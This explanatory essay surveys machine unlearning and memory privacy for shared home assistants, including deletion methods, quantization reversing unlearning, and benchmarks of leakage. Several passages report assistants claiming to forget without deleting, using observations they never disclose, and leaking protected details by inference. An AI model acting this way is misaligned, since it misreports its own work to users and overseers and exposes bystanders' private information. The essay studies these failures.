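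The savings disappear when many people ask for deletion, and a popular household device could probably get 60 requests in a day. A random deletion has a 0.95 probability of missing a given shard, so the probability that 60 random deletions all miss it is 0.95^60, or about 0.05. Even if the company handled the 60 requests together, it would have to retrain about 19 of the 20 shards. Handling them one at a time would mean 60 shard retrainings, up to three times the work of training everything once. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

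In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

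A company that can predict who will ask for deletion can arrange its shards accordingly. It could put everything from Dana's kitchen in one shard, so that closing the account affects only one model. This would help Chloe less, because the company may also have recordings of her from other friends' homes.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee also holds only if deletion requests don't depend on what the model has produced. Chloe would probably ask because an assistant had revealed something about her, so her request would break this condition. The paper's solution is to choose the shards independently of one another, so an example can land in more than one.

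SISA is still in use for small image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), but it is poorly suited to the language models behind assistants. A company has to plan for SISA before training, so it can't apply the method to a model it already has. The company would also have to run many models for every answer and combine their outputs by majority vote, which works better for labels such as "cat" than for whole paragraphs.

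### Adjusting the weights afterwards

For language models, researchers therefore mostly change the finished weights. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them the other way for the text to be forgotten. Done alone, this soon damages the rest of the model, so developers usually add a term for text the model should still handle well. The training then minimizes

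*L*(retain) − *λL*(forget),

where *L* measures how badly the model predicts a set of text and *λ* sets how strongly the method pushes it to forget.

A second approach changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts text. *KUDA* (2026) trains the model to shift its representations of the unwanted material away from their original values. The aim is to disrupt the knowledge itself rather than make a particular wording less likely.

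Researchers often score both kinds of method on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books. One MUSE score measures whether the model can still continue a passage that was meant to be deleted word for word, and another measures whether it can answer questions about the content. Further tests check whether the model retains what it was supposed to keep. WMDP, another common benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge.

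These scores measure a model's answers, not its weights. They also cover articles and books, which differ from a single remark in a kitchen. A large speech model trained on one recording of Chloe among those of millions of speakers may never be able to reproduce what she said. The results matter more for a model that a company has fine-tuned on one household's conversations.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

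Compressing a model that has passed these tests can restore the knowledge it was meant to forget. Companies often compress models by storing their weights at lower precision, a process called quantization, so that they take up less memory and can run on a phone. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues showed that quantization can undo unlearning, and later work has confirmed this. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the news articles they were meant to forget, but about 54% after compression to four bits per weight.

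Compressing a model can undo unlearning because compression rounds the model's weights. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.212 to 0.214, and compression rounds to the nearest 0.1. Both values become 0.2, so compression erases the change. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning. A change is certain to survive only if it exceeds half the distance between rounded values, but larger changes are more likely to damage the model.

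*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) shows this trade-off in Llama-2-7B, an older open model. Plain gradient ascent seemed to erase the targeted data almost completely, even after four-bit compression, but it did so by badly damaging the model's usefulness. Gentler methods often lost their effect after four-bit compression. Eight-bit compression, which rounds more finely, kept results closer to the uncompressed model's.

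Newer methods resist compression better. *KUDA* found no consistent return of knowledge on MUSE or WMDP after four-bit or eight-bit compression, although some scores moved and the four-bit model became somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method, MASC, also resists compression. The evidence is convincing for the books, where the question-answering score fell, but on the news articles that score rose from about 19 to 29, so I would call the protection partial.

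Further training may also bring knowledge back. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* cites a growing number of studies in which simple processing or light attacks recovered what a model had supposedly unlearned. The compression results give a reason to expect this, since a small change to the weights may be easy to reverse. If an assistant keeps learning from a household, new training data may also contain the same fact. If Ben talks about Chloe's treatment a month after the company unlearns it, the next update could teach it to the model again.

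Unlearned knowledge doesn't always come back, but a company should repeat its tests on the version it ships and after every update. A good score on the full-size model in a data center is weak evidence that a compressed copy on Ben's phone has forgotten the same information.

### Removing data and controlling answers

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing data's effect on a model's weights from suppressing certain outputs. Most unlearning methods for generative models suppress outputs, even when people describe them as removal. Perfect removal still wouldn't guarantee that a model never reveals the information.

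One argument that unlearning has limits is that models generalize. If a company deletes a phone number from the training data and retrains, the model can still generate phone numbers and might produce the deleted one. In a more worrying example, a company retrains without one person's records but keeps those of similar people. When someone gives the model that person's address and demographic details, it correctly infers the person's health status.

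The phone number seems to me the weaker example, because a model can generate Chloe's number by chance without linking it to her. Her first appointment seems weak too, since a model retrained without it has little from which to work out the date. But that model might infer her treatment if somebody mentions her symptoms, the name of her clinic and her sudden interest in wigs.

One could argue that the removal still worked, because the model is using other people's data and the questioner's clues, not Chloe's remark. Bogen and colleagues partly accept this. If the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data may be enough even if the model can still draw inferences. But if Chloe objects to her employer being able to find out about her treatment, it makes little difference to her whether the model retained her remark or inferred the treatment from other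 information.

A suppression filter can stop an assistant from discussing Chloe's health while the weights still contain what it learned, so anyone who gets the model without the filter may get the information too. The filter may also need a record of what to block, so the company might have to keep Chloe's diagnosis.

It is also unclear how much to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photos should include family pictures, or pictures with that person in the background. Chloe's request raises the same question about Ben's half of the conversation. Removing only her words leaves his reply ("I'm so sorry, when do you start?"), but removing both deletes something Ben may want to keep.

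An assistant with a separate memory can also undo unlearning without any change to its weights. Bogen and colleagues cite work on "ununlearning", in which a prompt supplies the forgotten knowledge and the model uses it as before. If the company removes information about Chloe from the weights but leaves "Chloe starts treatment in March" in Ben's notes, the assistant will retrieve the note and answer as if the information had never been removed.

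### Why the weights can't prove anything was removed

Suppose the company tells Chloe that it has retrained the model without her remark and gives an auditor the new weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the auditor can't confirm the company's claim from the weights, because different training data can produce the same weights.

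A typical training step takes a small batch of *b* examples, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (1/*b*) × Σ *g*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is the change suggested by example *x*, and *η* sets the size of the step. Many different batches can have nearly the same average. A company that wants to cheat can therefore look for a batch without Chloe's remark that would have moved the weights in almost the same way, and say that it used that batch. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they did it with standard models and datasets.

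They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder can point to an identical brick from another friend and say the castle contains that one. The castle hasn't changed, and nothing about it shows whose brick was used.

A full training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without Chloe's remark. An auditor could check the log by repeating each step and seeing whether it produces the next saved weights. But results differ slightly between computers, so the auditor has to allow a small error, and a forged step can fall within it. The company also has the genuine log, so it only needs to replace the steps that used the remark.

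Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, not of the resulting weights. A company would have to show, perhaps with cryptographic evidence, that it ran a suitable procedure. They also say that their result invalidates existing approximate methods insofar as those define success by closeness to a retrained model, since a company could then do nothing and claim to have unlearned.

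The argument is strong against a dishonest company, but Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly assume an honest one. A company that retrains the affected SISA shard without the remark has unlearned it, even if it can't prove this to an outsider. A failure to prove removal also doesn't prove that the data remains.

Auditors can sometimes show that a model still retains data a company claims to have deleted. If the model recites an unusual sentence that only one person ever said, the company's claim is very hard to believe, even if its deletion log looks complete. Failing to extract the data is weaker evidence that it was deleted, because the auditor may not have tried the right prompt.

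*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes testing whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the information it should have forgotten, rather than comparing the model with an unknown retrained one. If the model passes and also meets a condition on its usefulness, this implies a form of approximate unlearning. An auditor can measure this independence, and it is closer to what Chloe cares about than the exact values of the weights. But the test can't show whether the company used her remark in training, which she would need to know if she objects to the use itself.

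### Summaries that blend several people's remarks

An ambient assistant stores most of its information about Chloe in its notes rather than its weights. Notes are easier to delete, but one summary may combine her remark with things Ben and Dana said.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how often an assistant can still reveal a deleted record after a summary has drawn on it. They gave an assistant a made-up secret code, had the system summarize its records, and then deleted the record that contained the code. To test whether a correct answer could be a guess, they put a matching assistant through the same steps without giving it the code. Then they asked a single question ("What is my…?"). The assistant, running on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, gave the deleted code in 68% of 200 cases, or 64% when the cases used unfamiliar templates and vocabulary. The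 matching assistants never produced it.

These "summaries" just joined the old records, so the test shows what happens when a summary repeats everything. A real summary may leave the secret out. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which the memory contained summaries of key facts. After only the raw records were deleted, the leakage score in the worst-affected layer of memory was 0.20 with the model Gemma and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that an assistant shouldn't report a deletion as complete when it has removed only the original record.

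Saleh and colleagues then deleted every summary that drew on the forgotten record and rebuilt each one from the remaining records. The assistant recovered none of the codes. This is reassuring but not surprising, because the test system had a perfect list of which records went into each summary.

Rebuilding also requires the remaining records to exist. Apple's phone deletes the full transcript after condensing it, so it couldn't regenerate the recap with Chloe left out. Ben can delete the whole recap or edit her out by hand. Discarding sources early protects people from having those records stolen or obtained by court order, but it makes it harder to remove specific details from a combined summary. Keeping separate notes for each topic or person would reduce this conflict.

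Another approach tracks how many sources support each item. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) represents an assistant's memory as a graph that links raw records to the summaries and reflections derived from them. Deleting a record also deletes the items derived from it, unless other records still support them. This works well for "Dana's kitchen has a gas stove" but is riskier for "Chloe is ill", which might survive because Ben said it too. The system also keeps a list of deleted items and checks it during retrieval so they don't come back.

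Ohrimenko instead limits what the model reads. A chatbot usually gives the model the most recent messages each time it replies, so strictly deleting an early message means deleting everything the model wrote after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, picks up to five stored messages that seem relevant to the question and records which ones the model received. In the Paris example, it would delete four of the eight messages.

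This works better for separate questions to a chatbot than for conversation in a kitchen. A model needs the surrounding sentences to interpret "she's starting it in March", and those sentences may be about something else that Ben wants to keep.

A running assistant also keeps traces outside its notes, in its plans for unfinished tasks and in a cache of intermediate results that it saves to avoid processing the whole conversation again. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a memory record alone left leakage unchanged in the systems they tested. When they told the model to forget the information, it still revealed it every time they probed for it.

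One method for deleting information from a conversation goes back to the point just before the information entered and runs the rest again without it. In tests, the result was indistinguishable from a full reset, and the model reprocessed up to nine times less text. But rerunning the conversation can't undo something the assistant has already done, such as sending Dana a message about Chloe.

### Facts the assistant can work out again

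An assistant may reconstruct a deleted fact even if no surviving record states it. In another experiment, Saleh and colleagues split each code into a region, a word and a number, stored the parts in separate records, and left the rule for combining them in view. The complete code didn't appear anywhere in the memory. The table shows how much more often each model gave the right code than the matching assistants did, in cases built from familiar templates.

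| Model | Complete code still stored | Only its parts stored | Number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 82% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 96% | 92% | 0% |

Splitting the code barely protected it, and Qwen even did better with the parts. Without the number, no model could give the full code, but their answers usually still included the region and the word. A test that counts only complete answers would score this as perfect forgetting. Similarly, an assistant might forget Chloe's diagnosis but still say that she goes to a cancer clinic on Tuesdays.

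The experiment made the task easy by supplying the rule. In an earlier set of cases, where the parts were also in separate records, Qwen never recovered the complete code. People's lives are less orderly than a code, but they follow many familiar patterns. An assistant could infer a lot about Chloe from a reminder to drive her somewhere at 9 a.m., a search for parking near a clinic and a plan for her leaving party.

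Tracking sources doesn't fully solve this problem, because DeLLM's graph links messages only to replies the model wrote after seeing them. Suppose Ben hears Chloe's news in person and later asks the assistant for recipes for someone with no appetite. He is asking because he remembers what she said, but the graph doesn't link his question to her remark, so deleting the remark leaves the question.

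The assistant can also work out the fact and save it again. When Saleh and colleagues let Qwen write a recovered code back into memory, it gave the code in a new session in all 76 cases where it had recovered the code, compared with 64 when it couldn't write to memory. A filter that recognized the exact code blocked the new copy, but it couldn't remove the old traces or take back the answer. The filter would also miss paraphrases, and most of Chloe's news would return in that form.

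These failures are also hard to measure. In one test, the official scores for Mistral and Phi-3 showed no recovery, although the correct code appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's. The models had put the code in a field the scoring program didn't read, so an auditor who looked only at the scores would have passed both.

Deleting every clue would destroy much of what Ben legitimately wants to keep, including his reminder to drive Chloe. It makes more sense to keep the reminder and limit what the assistant may infer from it, and for whom. The assistant can then tell Ben when to leave without telling Dana why Chloe needs a lift.

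## Tests of whether shared assistants withhold and forget

To tell Ben when to leave without telling Dana why, an assistant has to treat them differently while drawing on the same stored conversation. Most tests of AI memory involve a single user and reward the assistant for remembering as much as possible, so they don't check for this. In *GATEMEM*, a benchmark released in June 2026, many people talk to one assistant and then question it.

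### Many people, one memory

The benchmark consists of 91 invented stories, called episodes, set in clinics, offices, universities and households. The average episode has 223 turns and 13 people. A household episode can include residents, partners, children, a nanny, a cleaner and a visiting technician, and its secrets include door codes, care routines and payments. The researchers wrote the episodes with help from a language model.

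The assistant takes in the turns in order. People state facts, correct them, change who may know what, and ask the assistant to forget things, all in ordinary language. At 2,218 hidden checkpoints, one of them asks a question. The assistant knows who is asking and has a general access policy, but it doesn't know what the question is testing. Each question counts towards one of three measures:

- utility (*U*), the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers completely and with current information;
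- access violations (*A*), the share of improper questions to which it reveals protected information;
- forgetting failures (*F*), the share of questions about deleted information to which it reveals or confirms that information.

The score is *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*). Suppose an assistant answers 80% of legitimate questions (*U*), leaks on 20% of improper ones (*A*) and reveals deleted information 30% of the time (*F*). It scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448.

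Because the score multiplies the three measures, an assistant can't do well by refusing everyone or by telling everyone everything. But extra helpfulness can make up for leaks. An assistant that answered only 44.8% of legitimate questions and never leaked anything would also score 0.448. Ben might prefer the more helpful assistant, but Chloe would surely prefer the one that never leaks.

Many of the improper questions are indirect. In one medical episode, a relative asks whether a patient is the one "with dermatology" or whether "this is the STI chart". One memory system labeled its reply as redacted but still linked the patient to an STI chart. Chloe's employer could likewise ask Dana's device whether Chloe leaves in March or April.

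### Results by method and model

The tests ran six models with seven ways of handling memory. The simplest puts the whole history into the prompt, up to the latest 300 turns. Two others retrieve up to 20 relevant turns, and one of these first filters them by who is asking and what the policy allows. The rest use dedicated memory systems, such as mem0.

No combination did well on all three measures. Using the whole history gave the best score in 21 of the 24 pairings of a model with a setting, including all six household ones. The highest score was 80.1%, for GPT-5.4 in the medical episodes. Household scores with the whole history were mostly lower:

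| Model | Legitimate questions answered | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.3% | 17.9% | 2.2% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 54.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 66.8% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 24.5% | 14.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 65.8% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 29.5% |

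Even the two strongest models leaked information in response to about one in six improper questions. GPT-4o-mini had the fewest access violations, but it answered only about a third of the legitimate questions.

Filtering by permission didn't help much in the home episodes. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of legitimate questions answered fell from 58.2% with plain retrieval to 41.3% with the filter, while access violations stayed at about 19%. In the office episodes, the same filter gave the best score for three of the six models. This may be because a job title is a good guide to what someone may know at work, whereas what a nanny may know often depends on something a parent said last week.

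Retrieval can also lead an assistant to reveal information it was asked to forget. A request to forget a door code is stored as another turn in the history, so if the system retrieves the code but misses the later request, the model lacks the information it needs to withhold the code. The same problem arises when the system retrieves a permission but misses its withdrawal. In a test on the medical episodes, retrieving only a few turns often missed evidence the assistant needed both to answer and to withhold information safely.

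### The cost of keeping the whole history

Using the whole history takes about three times as much text per question as retrieval. In the household episodes, GPT-4o-mini processed about 6,200 tokens (short pieces of text) per question with the whole history, and 1,800 to 2,000 with either kind of simple retrieval. But using the whole history was faster because there was no search index to build. It took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 14 to 16 for simple retrieval. The slowest memory system took more than four minutes.

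But these histories are short. A household episode contains about 5,500 tokens, roughly half an hour of steady talk, which Dana's device could hear over dinner. The method does poorly with much longer histories. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory setups. Its version of the method puts as much of the recent history in the prompt as fits. When conversations ran to 500,000 tokens or more, this version answered about 30% of questions correctly, while the dedicated memory systems answered 44% to 60% correctly.

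For anyone who wants the device to forget, the bigger objection to the whole-history method is that it leaves deleted remarks in the prompt, where the model can still read them. The method followed the recall rules best but had almost no retention rule. *GATEMEM* tests only what the assistant says after a deletion request, and explicitly doesn't certify that anything has been removed from databases, search indexes, caches or summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 2.2% failure rate therefore reflects what the model said, not whether the data was deleted. The whole-history method wouldn't meet Ohrimenko's standard for deletion, let alone the stricter one that Ameur and colleagues use.

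A low failure rate can also mean that the assistant never learned the fact. With GPT-5.4, mem0 failed on 9.2% of the household forgetting questions, lower than the whole-history method's 11.4%. But it answered only 25.5% of the legitimate questions, so it probably hadn't stored much in the first place.

Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a deletion only if the assistant could state the fact beforehand. The best system by this standard was MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype, which carried out 47% of 100 deletion requests. It only hides a deleted memory from search and keeps it in a log. Letta, another memory system, carried out 19%, and the other three carried out none. Some of these failures come from how the researchers connected the systems. The connection to mem0, for example, didn't include its delete function. Still, these assistants will often reply politely to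 a request to forget something without deleting it.

### What a recall policy gains and loses

CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests assistants that serve one user but deal with many outsiders. It gives a model stored facts about the user and a task such as applying for a loan. Only some of the facts belong in the application. The models revealed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld.

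Goel and colleagues ran a similar test with 729 messages to outsiders. They tried to reduce the leaks by adding a recall policy to MilaMem, under which a language model checks each retrieved memory and passes on sensitive ones only when the task clearly needs them.

| Measure | MilaMem alone | With the recall policy |
|---|---|---|
| Private details leaked | 35.3% | 16.7% |
| Messages with at least one leak | 57.6% | 31.8% |
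| Messages rated helpful | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| Messages both helpful and free of leaks | 30.9% | 46.0% |

This looks like a good tradeoff, although almost a third of the messages still leaked something. The results also cast doubt on using memory without a policy, because an assistant with no memory wrote a helpful message without leaks 33.2% of the time, more often than any of the five memory systems did without the policy. Memory made the messages more helpful, but it increased leaks more than it increased helpful messages.

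A cruder recall rule can reduce helpfulness far more. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the assistant only memories whose embeddings were close enough to the question's. Leaks from one area of a user's life into another fell from 56.2% to 24.4% of cases, but the assistant's failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Similarity is a poor guide to what is appropriate, because a memory of Chloe's treatment closely matches a question about her health, whoever asks it. Sorting the memories under headings such as "health" and "employment" reduced leaks by only about nine percentage points, but it didn't make the assistant less helpful.

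The test suite also includes user-set limits on what enters memory, much like FENCE's categories. These limits cut MilaMem's recall of prohibited facts from as much as 100% to at most 15.6%, but they also cut its recall of permitted facts from 100% to 84.5%.

### Secrets that the assistant never states

All of these scores depend mainly on whether the reply states or clearly implies the protected fact. A recipient may be able to infer it from much less.

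In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants write routine messages for users with a sensitive attribute, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. In one example, a user with diabetes needs a hotel room. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but it requests a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. A second model then read each message and made up to three guesses about the sender. The researchers took the rate of correct guesses when the assistant had the sensitive memories and subtracted the rate when it didn't.

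| Model, told not to overshare | States the attribute | Recipient can infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

These are worst-case figures, because a case counted as a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the attribute. A single reply would leak less often. But the researchers scored only cases where the task didn't require the assistant to act on the sensitive memories, so the clues it gave away were unnecessary. Removing the condition's name from the stored records made hardly any difference, which suggests that filtering out words like "diabetes" wouldn't help much.

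Chloe could easily be exposed this way. If Ben asks the assistant to book a cottage for a weekend with friends, it may request a fridge for Chloe's medicine and a bedroom next to the bathroom. Dana reads the booking and wonders why. Huang and colleagues suggest asking the user before sending a message that could give something away. This works when the secret is the user's own, but here the assistant would ask Ben, who might approve the message without noticing what it reveals about Chloe.

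An assistant can also infer a secret that nobody told it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A public directory entry in a third conversation shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. No single conversation reveals that the user is in counseling, but the three together do. The assistant may then mention the counseling in a packing list for the appointment.

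The researchers built 288 such cases and ran them through six memory systems, with a small open model writing the answers. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers named the person, the service, the place and the date. The six systems disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the model had the full history. Providing the full history worked best in *GATEMEM*, where the assistant must apply stated rules, but worst here, because it gives the model the most pieces of information to combine.

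The figures for the memory systems are lower partly because the systems lost information. One system passed on all the necessary pieces only about 60% of the time. The small model completed only about a fifth of the tasks even with a good memory system, so a stronger assistant might behave quite differently.

These cases are hard for any filter that checks conversations one at a time on their way into memory, because each one is harmless when it arrives. Yang and colleagues tried several remedies on two of the memory systems:

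- A privacy instruction roughly halved disclosure in one system but barely changed it in the other.
- Masking personal details stopped disclosure completely, but in one system it also cut task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%.
- Replacing the names and codes that linked records to one another cut disclosure from 13.9% to 5.6% in one system and from 11.1% to 1.4% in the other, though the assistant became less helpful on tasks that needed the content.
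- A second model that edited each answer before release almost eliminated disclosure, but it had extra information about what each task permitted.

The result for linking names lends some support to Apple's decision not to label speakers. Without labels, it might be harder for an assistant to connect something Chloe said in March with something she said in May.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a secret in a model's prompt can leave statistical traces in its replies on other subjects, even when the model refuses to reveal the secret. Reading the traces requires a program trained on that model's output, so this is a concern for companies rather than for a guest worried about Dana. A judge who reads the replies and finds no secret therefore hasn't shown that the replies don't leak it.

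### What a home robot notices while fetching the keys

An ambient assistant also learns things that nobody mentions. Rahman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Task*, tested this with PERIPHERY-BENCH, in which a simulated home robot carries out 24 requests, such as fetching a charger or finding the owner's keys. The robot sees the house only through its camera. Each house contains four things that no request mentions:

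- a shortcut, such as an arrow on the floor that usually points to the room with the requested item;
- a trait of the owner, such as a love of Harry Potter, with one clue in each of several rooms;
- a growing hazard, such as a puddle spreading towards a power strip;
- a decoy, such as a cat that moves at random.

Every house also has a version without the patterns. The researchers ran four agents through 360 episodes and compared each agent's actions with what it wrote.

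The agents often used patterns that they didn't mention. With the shortcut present, GPT-6.1 Sol went to the right room first 23 percentage points more often, but it described the shortcut in only 7% of episodes. Gemini 4 Argon never named the owner's interest while it worked. When the researchers later asked it everyday questions, such as what to give the owner for a birthday, its advice drew on that interest 80 points more often than in houses without the clues.

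The agents also often failed to speak up when they should have. Across 60 episodes with a growing hazard and no special instructions, only one warning reached the owner. The agents could see the problem, since all four said the hazard was growing when they looked at the same images in order with no task to do. When the owner asked to hear about anything unusual, the agents reported more real patterns but also more imaginary ones. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed to see a pattern in 79% of the episodes that had none, up from 33% without that request.

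Rahman and colleagues treat noticing a real pattern as always desirable, and think an agent may use its owner's tastes without saying so. That is reasonable when the pattern is a liking for Harry Potter, but much less so when it is a guest leaving a bag from the same clinic in the hall every Tuesday. The researchers acknowledge the privacy problem but don't judge whether an agent should infer personal traits at all. The inference alone may harm a guest, particularly if it is wrong.

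The memory results suggest that it is hard to find out what a device has learned. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a handover note for a colleague, it mentioned 2% of the patterns. Given a checklist that mixed real patterns with false ones, it recognized 84% of the real ones. A tick doesn't prove that the agent had made the connection before it saw the list. But if Chloe asked Dana's robot what it knew about her, its answer could leave out most of what it could work out from a checklist.

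### How far the tests apply to a real kitchen

These tests leave out much of the difficulty an ambient device faces. In *GATEMEM*, the text is clean, every turn has a named speaker, and the person asking is always correctly identified. Dana's device has to work from overlapping voices, may mistake one guest for another, and speaks its answers aloud, where others can hear them. Even with perfect identification, DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked on 17.9% of improper household questions. If the device sometimes mistakes Dana for Ben, it will leak more than that.

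Unlike Chloe, the people in the tests also know the assistant is there and can tell it to keep something private or forget it. Goel and colleagues note that their tests cover only a single user's private memory.

In other ways the tests may be too harsh. Researchers wrote many of the questions to trick the assistant, whereas most questions people ask in a kitchen are about dinner or the car keys. The models in the June benchmark are also well behind the best ones now available. But the results for newer models in *InferPriv* and *Beyond the Task* give little reason to think that models' discretion has improved as quickly as their ability.

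Language models also did most of the grading. In *GATEMEM*, people rechecked about half of the results from one run and agreed with the model at least 97.7% of the time. HEAMS and the counseling example have not yet been checked this way. The comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the percentages, since the same judge graded every method.

A good score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained six models on harmless examples of an office assistant that looks things up without asking. Afterwards the models did 15% worse on CIMemories on average, and 70% worse on a test of what assistants share when using tools. Models trained to ask first barely changed. In a related experiment, training on sympathetic conversations made two models 20% to 24% worse on the tool-use test, while their standard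 safety scores changed by at most 2%. These were older models, but a company that makes its kitchen assistant warmer or more proactive should check again whether it still withholds private information.

A more realistic test could have volunteers cook dinner together in a real kitchen and mention invented secrets, some while the device's owner is upstairs. A week later, the owner, the guests and a stranger could each ask the device about the evening, out loud and with other people in the room.

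## The audience rule for recalling what was said

In most of those tests, the model could read the secret it was supposed to withhold, and in *GATEMEM* even the strongest models sometimes leaked it. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes a recall rule under which the model never reads anything that the people present aren't allowed to hear, so the rule doesn't rely on the model's discretion.

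Each stored item has an audience, the set of people entitled to have it repeated to them. By default, these are the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. Before each reply, the system checks who is present now. It adds an item to the model's context (the text the model reads before answering) only if all of them belong to the item's audience:

*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*m*)

*C* is the current turn of the conversation, *V*(*C*) is the set of people who would see or hear the reply, and Aud(*m*) is the audience of item *m*. The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the first set is also in the second.

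Suppose Dana, Ben and Chloe plan a holiday together, and Dana and Chloe later discuss a present for Ben. When Dana and Ben talk to the assistant, it can use the holiday plans but not the conversation about the present.

### What follows from the rule

The assistant may recall at least as much for a smaller group as for a larger one that includes it. If the assistant may use an item while Dana, Ben and Chloe are together, all three belong to the item's audience. When Chloe leaves, Dana and Ben still belong to that audience, so the assistant may still use the item. In general, if *V*₁ ⊆ *V*₂ and *V*₂ ⊆ Aud(*m*), then *V*₁ ⊆ Aud(*m*).

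The rule also keeps an item from newcomers. If a neighbor, Eli, wasn't there when Chloe spoke, he isn't in the audience of her remark. Because everyone present must be in the audience, the remark stays out of the context while he is in the room, however he phrases his request.

The content of an item cannot widen its audience. If someone tells the assistant "everyone may know this", the system still sets the audience based on who was there.

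The rule also limits what the assistant can reveal by inference. In the counseling example, a model combined three harmless records into a secret. Under the audience rule, everything in the context is public, was said in front of everyone present, or has been expressly opened to them. The people present could therefore have worked out the secret themselves, though most people wouldn't remember all the pieces.

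If the system can't establish who is present, it withholds everything except public items. If it can't establish who was present when somebody said something, it doesn't store the remark. Liu's system also gives the same "not found" reply whether an item doesn't exist or is off limits, so withholding information about Chloe wouldn't reveal that the device has stored something about her.

### Summaries and permissions

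Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, extends the rule to derived records. The system can write a separate summary for each audience. If it has to combine sources, the summary is available only to people in every source's audience. For example, a summary that combines a conversation among Dana, Ben and Chloe with one among Dana, Ben and Eli is available only to Dana and Ben. If the system has lost track of a summary's sources, it doesn't use the summary.

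Intersection kept the combined record available in all eight test cases, whereas a policy of suppressing such records kept none available. But each additional source can shrink the audience. Ameur and colleagues found that a session summary can draw on well over a hundred remarks, and in a busy household few people would have heard all of them.

To share an item more widely, someone has to make a grant, an authenticated decision to open one item to one exact group. Grants don't combine. If one grant covers Ben and Dana and another covers Ben and Eli, the assistant still can't bring up the item when Dana and Eli are both there, because telling them together would also reveal to each that the other knows. Summaries don't inherit grants, so withdrawing a grant doesn't leave behind a summary with the wider audience.

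Withdrawing a grant takes effect at the next call to the model, though Liu didn't test this. It doesn't erase the item, so a thief or a court that obtains the files can still read it.

### What the 10,000 histories tested

Liu generated 10,000 synthetic histories in which several people share facts with an assistant in private and group conversations. Two separately built memory stores that used the audience rule assembled 200,000 contexts for the model, none of which contained an item the rule forbids. Unrestricted retrieval, which ranks items only by relevance, put forbidden items into 82% of its 100,000 contexts.

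The zero is less of a discovery than it sounds. An earlier test with 79 scenarios also found no forbidden items, and Liu acknowledges that this result "holds by construction". A forbidden item can't get through if the software identifies everyone correctly, records where each item came from, and checks every route from memory to the model. On those conditions, the following are guaranteed:

- nobody outside an item's authorized audiences receives it;
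- smaller gatherings can recall at least as much as larger ones;
- uncertainty about who is present leaves only public items;
- a summary's audience is no wider than that of any of its sources.

The experiment mainly shows that the programmers implemented the rule correctly. The tests also caught 71 deliberately broken versions of the code. The 82% figure comes from histories that Liu designed to contain tempting forbidden facts, so it doesn't show how often ordinary assistants would make this mistake.

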